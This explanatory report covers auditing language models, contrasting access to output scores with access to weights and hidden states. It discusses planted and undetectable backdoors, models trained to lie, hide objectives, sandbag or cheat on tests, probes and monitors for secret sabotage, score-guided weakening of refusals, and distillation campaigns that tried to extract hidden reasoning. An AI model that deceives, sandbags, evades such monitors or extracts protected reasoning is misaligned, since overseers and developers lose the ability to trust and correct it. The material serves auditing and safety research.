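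Marconato and colleagues also asked which findings from probes would carry over between models with the same next-token probabilities. Suppose a linear probe on the final hidden state after a passage can predict how the model would answer if the next words were "Is the text written in English?" They proved that, under suitable conditions, this holds in all such models or in none. The main condition is that the probe relies only on parts of the hidden state that affect the scores. Other regularities may not carry over. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model but not in another with the same scores.

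Both theorems concern the final hidden state and assume that the two models' probabilities are exactly equal.

### Why nearly equal scores are not enough

Auditors never observe exact equality between two models' probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have almost identical probabilities even when no linear change of coordinates would match up their final hidden states. They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between two models' log-probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities.

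KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so differences among improbable tokens hardly affect it, although they carry much of the information about the hidden state. Suppose one model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9998, 0.00015 and 0.00005, and another model swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only about 0.0001, but the hidden states must differ because the second token is three times as likely as the third in one model and a third as likely in the other.

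Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models that show the effect. They kept the hidden states fixed and multiplied the rows of the output matrix by increasingly large numbers, so both models gave the same top answer a higher probability. Similarity in the table is a correlation that would be 1 if a linear change of coordinates could match the two sets of hidden states.

| Length of the output rows | KL divergence | Similarity of hidden states |
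|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

These models were designed to make the point, and the evidence from ordinary training is weaker. Two image classifiers, trained the same way, had nearly equal test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a similarity of only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not nearly equal even though their losses were. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar hidden states, which suggests the problem may be milder in large models.

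Nielsen and colleagues defined another distance between models, which gives improbable answers as much weight as probable ones, and proved that a small value guarantees similar hidden states. The guarantee is hard to use. For a distance of ε and a model of width d, it limits dissimilarity to 2dε on a scale where 1 means no similarity. At a width of 4,096, ε must be below about 0.0001 for the limit to rule anything out. An auditor would also need log-probabilities for almost the whole vocabulary, and a top-20 list omits the improbable tokens.

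Imitations give auditors limited evidence about a closed model's internal workings. A developer or an outsider can train a copy that closely matches the model's probabilities and then inspect the copy's hidden states, but what they find might not be true of the original. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability as an open problem for the layers before the last.

### A case where hidden states hold more than text probability

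A study of grammar shows how the score that auditors use most, a sentence's average log-probability, can miss what a model has learned about grammar. The score also depends on the sentence's length, its meaning and the frequency of its words. A grammatical sentence can be unlikely because it is long or says something odd, while an ungrammatical one can be quite common. For example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a mistake that people often make.

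In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden states separate grammar from likelihood. They took 50,000 sentences from news articles and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at each sentence's last token to tell the originals from the damaged copies, with a separate probe for each of six open-weight base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They tested the probes on three collections of sentences that linguists designed or labelled. The table gives each method's AUROC as a range, from the bottom of the lowest model's 95% confidence interval to the top of the highest model's.

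| Test collection | Average log-probability | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probes' scores correlated only weakly to moderately with log-probability (0.09 to 0.47), which suggests that the probes measured something besides likelihood. Log-probability did better than the probes at telling plausible sentences, such as "The actor won the award", from implausible but grammatical ones, such as "The actor won the battle". Probes trained only on English generally beat log-probability in six other languages. On Russian sentences, the probe for Gemma 2 9B reached 0.65, compared with 0.47 for log-probability.

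The best layers were mostly in the middle of the network, such as layer 11 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the idea that a model can compute something on the way to its answer that is less visible by the end.

Comparing probes on a hidden state of thousands of numbers with a single log-probability per sentence doesn't show that the full list of logits lacks the information. The final hidden state and the full list of logits are interchangeable for a linear probe, so a fair test of score access would be to train a linear probe on all the logits at the last token. The hidden-state probes were also trained on labelled examples, which the log-probability method didn't use.

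An auditor can also learn more from log-probabilities by comparing closely matched sentences. BLiMP consists of such pairs, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". When Wang and colleagues compared the sentences within each pair, the grammatical one had the higher log-probability 75% to 80% of the time, and the probes identified it 80% to 88% of the time. Matching removes most of the differences in length and meaning, along with most of the probes' advantage.

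### What the weights leave open

An auditor with the weights could tell the two loan networks apart by reading the formulas. But a large model has billions of weights, so an auditor needs a simpler description of what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for one by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for some behaviour, and working out which algorithm it runs.

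In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this search leads to a single answer. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, the same rule as in the loan example. They checked every possible circuit and found 85 that followed the rule perfectly on their own. Each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

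They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when the researchers changed the neurons' values. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. The problem grew with network size, and the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five. The problem shrank when one network had to learn several rules at once, but only up to four rules.

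These totals overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that different-looking circuits in real language models may implement the same mechanism. They used an automated method to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All the circuits performed one simple task, copying a token from earlier in the text, but the researchers varied how common the tokens were.

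Circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but this does not necessarily mean that the models handle the tokens differently. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests could detect a real difference, since they distinguished two separate rules that Makou and colleagues had trained small models to follow.

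Even a successful intervention can leave the mechanism uncertain. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small models questions that require two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz replaced the values of 12 selected neurons with the values they had when the model was asked only about the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the first step's answer (Simba in the example) to the correct one. Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

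Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the preference on their own. Changing the preference is therefore not enough to show that those 12 neurons contain the step from Simba to Scar. The study is small, and Yavuz identified these separate subsets from the models' logits without checking what text the models would produce.

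Researchers also have to decide how complicated the translation between a network and its explanation may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. An explanation therefore means little unless its author says what kind of translation it uses.

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it helps people predict or control a model. Narrow questions are also easier to settle than complete explanations. For example, anyone who can read u can check whether it differs between the two agencies in a loan network, whatever algorithm they think the network follows.

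### Unseen inputs and unseen mechanisms

With more queries, an auditor can find failures on inputs they haven't tried, but they can't distinguish two mechanisms that give the same output for every input. The loan networks, for example, have only four possible inputs, and an auditor who tests all four still can't tell which mechanism each network uses.

The mechanism can still matter when a model changes. Networks 1 and 2 pass the same audit today, but if the bank later fine-tunes only the last step of its model, the weights that combine u and v, only Network 2 could become biased. Reducing its weight on v from 1 to 0.2 would make it largely disregard a report from agency B alone, while still acting on one from agency A. In Network 1, no choice of these weights could make the model treat the agencies differently.

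A network's mechanism also determines its output on inputs that the auditor can't submit. If x and y were both 0.5, Network 1 would output 1 and Network 2 would output 0. Ordinary queries can't reveal this difference, because the agencies send only whole reports, just as users send only whole tokens. An auditor with the weights could feed in such values directly.

Nobody can try every prompt, and someone can exploit this to hide a behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors, planted behaviours that appear only when an input contains a secret trigger. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a loan classifier, and the company secretly keeps the ability to get any application approved by changing a few details.

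*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can add to any classifier a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will find. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that secure digital signatures exist. Even an auditor who can also query the original, clean classifier has no efficient way to find an input on which the two classifiers' outputs, including their scores, differ.

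For some kinds of model, the weights don't reveal a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues studied two simple types of network with one hidden layer. They proved that an auditor with the complete network and its training data could not efficiently tell whether it contained a backdoor, assuming that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result to deep networks, with a guarantee that holds however much computing power the auditor has.

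The theorems show that a skilled and malicious trainer could hide a backdoor from an audit of scores or weights, so a clean audit can't by itself rule out sabotage by whoever trained the model. They don't imply that every backdoor is as well hidden, or that faults that arise by accident in training are as hard to find.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore discuss defences that don't require anyone to find the backdoor. In one, the trainer proves that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly, including the random choices. This is most practical when the customer specifies the procedure and pays only for the computing, and much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise. Another defence adds random noise to each input before the model processes it, which can disrupt a trigger. But the noise has to be larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and a trainer who knows how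 much noise to expect can design the trigger to survive it.

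## How much more do auditors find when they can see inside the model?

Proofs can show what an auditor could learn in principle, but not how much deeper access helps in an ordinary audit. Researchers measure this by taking models whose faults they already know, usually because they planted them, and comparing how well auditors do with different levels of access. The results vary widely. In Liu and Yang's stroke study, having the weights made almost no difference, while in other experiments auditors who saw only a model's answers did no better than guessing.

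### Access, queries and computing power

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) varied three resources at once: how much of the model an auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a probe the auditor could train. The probes were small neural networks that predicted the answer to the audit question from whatever the auditor could see. The auditor first saw only the model's output, then also its scores, and then its hidden layers, added one at a time starting with the one nearest the output. If two combinations of resources work equally well, an auditor who can't get more access could ask for more queries instead.

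In one task, the probes estimated a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate two averages.

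Access mattered much more in a task about dishonest reporting, where the developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. For example, a bank asked about one applicant might send back its decision on another. To make the swap hard to detect, the researchers chose the nearest input that got the opposite prediction with similar confidence. Probes given only predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. Adding the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard. The probe also received the input the auditor had submitted, so it could learn to detect when the hidden state came from a different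 one.

The experiment assumes that a developer who swaps a response also hands over the hidden states that go with it. Goyal and colleagues expect that forging consistent hidden states across several layers would be harder than changing a prediction, but they didn't test this. An auditor with a full copy of the weights wouldn't need a probe, because they could run the query themselves and compare the results.

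These classifiers reduce the eight numbers in their last hidden layer to a single logit, which can't contain everything in the layer. In a language model, the full list of logits usually determines the final hidden state, so the 0.06 gain from the last hidden layer is a poor guide to what an auditor with all of a language model's scores would miss.

### Detecting lies in language models

For their third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and tested whether probes could detect lies in a model's replies. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the training transcripts, a user asked whether a statement was true, and a system prompt instructed the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave the wrong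 answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probes' input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

Adding access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probes' AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes reached 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 they reached with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

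The value of access also depended on the model. Probes using only the reply text reached 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. More transcripts could make up for the missing hidden layers on Mistral, which was the exception to the general pattern. A regulator who set an access requirement after testing one model could easily ask for too much or too little on another.

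The probes received very little of the information in the scores, so the experiment doesn't show that scores are worth much less than hidden states. Goyal and colleagues reduced all the log-probabilities for a reply to eight summary numbers, while each hidden layer supplied 256. A 50-token reply from a model with Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens has about 6.4 million logits. The first visible layer was 97% of the way through the network, close to the final hidden state. A linear probe can work as well from the full list of logits as from that final state. A probe that used all the logits might therefore have achieved much of the 0.13 gain without any hidden layer, but nobody has run that test.

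Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on three kinds of lies that were not in the training data. In the first, a model denied knowing an answer after the user revealed a harmful purpose. In the second, a model chose a different answer from its usual one for a similar user. In the third, a model claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and all the transcripts, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones.

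More access sometimes made the probes worse. On lies in which a model changed its answer, the AUROC was highest with the eight-number summary and fell as the researchers added hidden states. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. When the probes had access to hidden layers, training on more transcripts also tended to lower their results on new lies. One plausible explanation is that the eight numbers describe the model's confidence, which may change in similar ways across many kinds of lies. The hidden states also contain traces of the instruction to deceive, and a probe that learns to detect the instruction will fail on lies that arise without one. Hidden states are therefore most useful to auditors who have good examples of the kind of lie they are looking for, which auditors searching for unknown problems usually lack.

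### Other comparisons of lie detectors

Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in which probes on hidden states did only slightly better than detectors without access to those states. Two larger studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about probes, using some of the same models.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested a lie detector that uses only output scores. After a reply that might be a lie, the auditor asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and records the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each. A classifier then predicts from these 50 numbers whether the model lied, on the theory that lying slightly changes how a model answers whatever comes next. The researchers compared this detector with two probes on hidden states. One, the Did-You-Lie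 probe, reads the hidden state as the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied.

They tested the detectors on models instructed to lie and on 13 versions of two Qwen models that they had fine-tuned to hide something. One version, for example, assumed that every user was a woman and denied knowing the user's gender. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Guessing scores 0.5.

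| Detector | Data used | Models instructed to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | log-probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Apollo probe | hidden states during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | hidden states at a follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Another language model, which read the target's written reasoning, scored highest on the trained models, at 0.82. But the comparison favoured it, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only replies whose reasoning showed that the target knew the truth.

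They also compared scores and hidden states more directly by keeping the 50 unrelated questions but training the classifier on the resulting hidden states instead of the log-probabilities. Across the models instructed to lie, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76. The hidden states contain more information, but the useful part may have been harder to extract from thousands of numbers than from 50.

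In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results from probes after training them on up to 152,980 transcripts. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, and the AUROC was above 0.90 on five. The hidden states evidently contained more usable information than the earlier probes had extracted.

The same study also tried a simple measure based on scores. The auditor asks the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and takes the log-probability of the answer that admits lying minus that of the answer that denies it. Across the eight models, this measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Models that had learned to deny their goals in words still gave the admission a relatively higher probability after a lie. An auditor could make this measurement from a short list of top candidates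 if the API returned scores and let the auditor switch reasoning off.

Probes had a clearer advantage at catching agents that secretly carried out a second task while doing the one the user had requested. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of simulations and 0.980 in another, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The advantage was easier to see at the low false alarm rates a practical monitor needs. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3 did.

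### Finding a hidden objective

A lie detector is useful when an auditor already knows what to ask, but an auditing game tests whether auditors can find a fault without knowing what it is. One team plants the fault in a model, and other teams look for it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They gave a model 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these supposed preferences, and further training taught it to conceal that objective.

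*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed had only API access. The game therefore can't show which of the two made the difference, and because only one team failed, skill or luck could have mattered too. The data alone might have been enough, because Marks and colleagues had trained the model partly on documents that described the behaviour, and an auditor searching the data could have read them. Separating the two effects would require giving some teams only the weights and others only the data.

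Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, later found traces of the same beliefs using neither hidden states nor training data. They studied an open replica of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, and compared its logits with those of the original Llama model on ordinary text. For a token v after a text x, they calculated

Δ(v, x) = logit in the fine-tuned model − logit in the original model

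At each position, they picked the tokens whose logits had risen most, typically the top 100, and counted how often each token appeared in these lists. About 1,000 texts of 30 tokens each were usually enough. The texts were unrelated to the hidden beliefs, but "Kotlin", a programming language featured in one of the beliefs, ranked fifth and "chocolate" ranked eighth. The highest-ranked tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. When the text was Spanish or multilingual, words for colours also appeared, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

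In separate tests, Kocher and colleagues compared this method with one that uses differences between hidden states. The output scores (logits) gave more relevant tokens and helped an AI investigator more, whether the fine-tuning data was pure or mixed with twice as much ordinary text. Scores can therefore be more useful than hidden states if the auditor has a good way to read them. But the method needs scores for many tokens from the model both before and after fine-tuning, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial model. Kocher and colleagues also knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw only the word "chocolate" would still have to work out that it concerned recipes and that the model expected a reward for it.

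Auditors can sometimes learn more by fine-tuning a model than by looking inside it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors tried to detect models that deliberately did badly on certain tests. Text-only methods failed because the models imitated weaker ones. Probes looked promising, but the auditors found them too hard to interpret and calibrate to trust the results. According to Kocher and colleagues, the team classified only one of five models correctly. But *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* also reports that fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the full abilities of every sandbagging model. Auditors could do this through an API that allowed fine-tuning, even without access to hidden states. These models hid their abilities until someone entered a password, and it might be harder to restore the abilities of a model that decided for itself to do badly.

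### AuditBench's 56 models

One game gives only a few results, so Sheshadri and colleagues made auditing repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

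The most effective tools got text from the model in unusual ways. In text completion, the model continues a document without the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues from there. The scaffolded versions of these tools use another model to write many different prompts and return all the results together.

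| Extra tool | Needs the weights | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | no | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | no | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | no | 51.6% |
| None, ordinary chat only | no | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | no | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | no | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

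On the models that were easiest to audit, the five tools that used hidden states raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while scaffolded text completion reached 86.6%. Individual tools did help with some behaviours. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into features that people can interpret more easily, the investigator detected scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs on one model, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. With scaffolded prefilling, however, the investigator detected it in 15 of 16.

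The table is limited evidence against the value of access to weights. The text tools did no better than ordinary chat without scaffolding, so most of their advantage came from the second model. The tools that used hidden states had no comparable help in choosing what to ask. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence. For example, when a sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, the investigator asked general coding questions and missed that the model was cheating on its tests. The best text tools also require more control than most chat services offer, since an auditor can't use raw text completion if the provider accepts only ordinary messages. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't include a tool that read output scores.

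In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had found a similar pattern with smaller secrets. They trained models to know a forbidden word, follow a coded instruction in the prompt or assume the user's gender, but to deny this when asked. A small language model acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret. With prefilling and user sampling, it guessed the instruction or the gender correctly more than 90% of the time. Tools that read the hidden states also helped with these two secrets, though less, and no tool helped much with the forbidden word when the auditor asked about it directly. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its hidden states may contain little trace of it at that moment.

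### Bias that ordinary input tests missed

Bias audits usually swap one detail of an input, such as an applicant's gender. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, changed the hidden state instead. They ran texts with feminine and masculine associations through a model and used the differences between their hidden states to find a direction, v, that represented gender. They then gave the model loan applications that didn't mention gender. For each one, they removed the part of the hidden state h that lay along this direction, added a chosen amount λ of v, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation:

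h′ = (h − part of h along v) + λv

Moving λ from −1 to 1 shifts the model's representation of the applicant from masculine to feminine. If the predicted credit risk changes steadily with λ, the model's decision depends on gender. The table compares this test with two that change only the input. Differences are in percentage points, and negative numbers mean that the model rated women as lower risks.

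| Model | Stated gender changed | Hidden state steered | Strongly gendered names added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| A finance version of Llama 3 8B | 1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

For Llama 3.1, the ordinary test suggested almost no bias, while steering suggested a lot. But adding names that nearly always belong to one sex revealed most of the same bias without changing the hidden states, so the ordinary test fell short because it was poorly chosen, not because it lacked access to the model's internals. All the input tests for credit risk used scores, since the researchers compared the probabilities of "Good" and "Bad". This makes the study one of the few that compare score access with weight access. Its results suggest that steering can help an auditor notice a weak test, and that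 a better input test can then confirm the finding.

Steering can also mislead. The researchers asked Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, to judge defendants from short samples of their speech. Steering towards the model's representation of Black speakers raised the conviction rate by 19.7 points on their measure. A second direction, built from different texts and applied at a different layer, raised it by only 4.6. Replacing white speakers' dialect with African American dialect in the input raised the rate by 2.9 points, but stating the defendant's race lowered it by 14.7 points for Black defendants. Both steering tests raised the rate, but an auditor who had run only one of these tests would have been far too confident about the size of the bias. The numbers are not quite on the same scale, because the steering results are slopes and the others are differences between groups. Steering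 may also produce a hidden state that no real defendant's words would produce.

### Why the results conflict

The disagreement comes partly from differences between the tasks. If the outputs contain the answer and the auditor knows which inputs to try, as with a fairness gap, the auditor can learn most of what they need by making more queries. If a developer has replaced the outputs, more queries don't help until the auditor has something to check the outputs against. A hidden objective falls between these cases, because evidence of it would appear in the text if the auditor found the right prompt, but that prompt is hard to find.

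How much auditors find also depends on the quality of their tools. On largely the same set of models, the probes gave weak results in June 2026 and strong ones in October, with no change in access. An experiment that compares a good text tool with a poor probe measures how well each was built, and the ranking can reverse within months.

The artificial targets may be a more serious problem. Researchers need to know the correct answer in advance, so they usually plant a behaviour with a short round of fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces inside a model. Cywiński and colleagues saw this in an early version of their study, where tools that read hidden states worked unrealistically well on the forbidden word. The advantage disappeared when they mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data. In AuditBench, tools that used hidden states beat ordinary chat on models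 that had learned their behaviour from documents and had mild training against confessing. With stronger training against confessing, the same tools made the investigator slightly worse. Real problems that develop over months of training may not resemble either group of models.

Some models trained to lie may not be lying. A model that has learned to give a false answer might believe it, or might have learned the response as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For instance, one earlier model was trained to think its user was a woman, but 23% of its replies in new situations assumed a man. When a probe finds no lie in a model like that, the probe may be right, because the model may have been mislabeled as lying. Cooney and colleagues' own models were more consistent,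 but the researchers had confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the models' reasoning, so the results may not apply to a model that also hides its reasoning.

Most of these experiments also can't show how useful scores are, because they compare text with hidden states and skip the scores in between. When researchers did compare scores with hidden states, as in the 50 unrelated questions, the question about truthfulness and the search for boosted tokens, the scores did about as well or better. But these tests were small or specialised, and researchers had altered most of the models or told them to misbehave. A more general test would train the same kind of probe on the same transcripts, using in turn the text, the top 20 scores, the full list of logits and each hidden layer. It would also need to include kinds of misbehaviour that were not in the training data, because Goyal and colleagues'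 probes lost most of their accuracy on those.

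## Why do developers withhold scores, and how can access be given safely?

Carlini and colleagues note that people usually attribute developers' secrecy about their models to competition and safety, and both reasons apply to scores. With enough scores, a competitor can recover a model's width and part of its last layer, a user can partly reconstruct a company's hidden instructions, and anyone can look for traces of private documents in the training data. Scores also help people attack a model's safeguards. An attacker who rewords a forbidden request and gets another refusal learns little from the text. With scores, the attacker might see that the probability of a refusal fell from 99.9% to 99%, then keep that wording and build on it.

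The threat that developers discussed most in 2026 was distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation is often legitimate. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who heads a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Google distilling its fast Gemini Flash models from its larger ones. Toner adds that academics commonly distil commercial models, and that companies mostly accept this if the result won't compete with their products.

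### Why a probability teaches more than a word

Let pᵢ be the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ the student's. Training lowers a loss, which the student's developer can calculate from one sampled token y or from the teacher's full list of probabilities:

loss from one token = −ln q(y)

loss from the full list = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, for all tokens i

Sampled tokens match the model's scores on average, but a single sample is a very noisy estimate of them. To estimate a token's probability p to within about 10% by sampling, the student's developer needs roughly (1 − p) / (0.01 × p) samples. In the three-token example, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, that is about 50 samples for the first token, 300 for the second and 1,000 for the third, while one list of scores gives all three probabilities exactly.

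Training on another model's output probabilities can help a lot when data is scarce. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a speech recogniser on 3% of the available recordings. It classified 44.5% of test frames correctly when trained with ordinary labels, and 57.0% when trained with the probabilities of a model that had been trained on all the recordings. That larger-data model classified 58.9% correctly.

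A language model's scores probably help less than this per token. In code or formulaic prose, the next token is often almost certain, so the sampled token gives nearly as much information as the full list of scores. A student also learns from millions of prompts, which averages out much of the sampling noise. If the two models split text into different tokens, the student's developer also has to translate one model's probabilities into the other's vocabulary.

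### The campaigns of 2026

Distillers have managed without scores. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that set up about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Others had Claude grade answers, which would provide the rewards for training a student model by reinforcement learning.

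The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts had also sought a model's reasoning. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning, and the prompts tried to get the full version, partly by telling Gemini to keep its thinking in the user's language. Google says it recognised the attack in real time. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade OpenAI's defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

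Anthropic and Google describe copiers collecting text. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns no scores, yet Claude was still a major target. Anthropic has since measured how much a model's reasoning helps a copier. According to 许's Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, student models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with 71.8% for those trained on summaries. The comparison doesn't include a student trained on scores, so it can't show how much scores would have added.

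Anthropic's restrictions therefore protect the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, users of the company's newest models can no longer change the earlier messages, tools or system prompt around a piece of reasoning during a conversation. On some slightly older models, the rule applies only to new accounts. Classifiers also block attempts to extract the reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language, and Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September 2026. *Preserved thinking* also reports that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic.

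Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these measures cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens, not all text. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that Chinese developers turned to Gemini for distillation after OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences. Distillers can also buy records of conversations from third parties, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers harder to stop than direct attacks.

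It is uncertain how much distillation helps a competitor. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) links the new defences to delays in Chinese releases, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5, but new limits on overseas computing power arrived at about the same time. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and points out that it can't be used to steal a whole model. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), Sokhansanj wants policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions.

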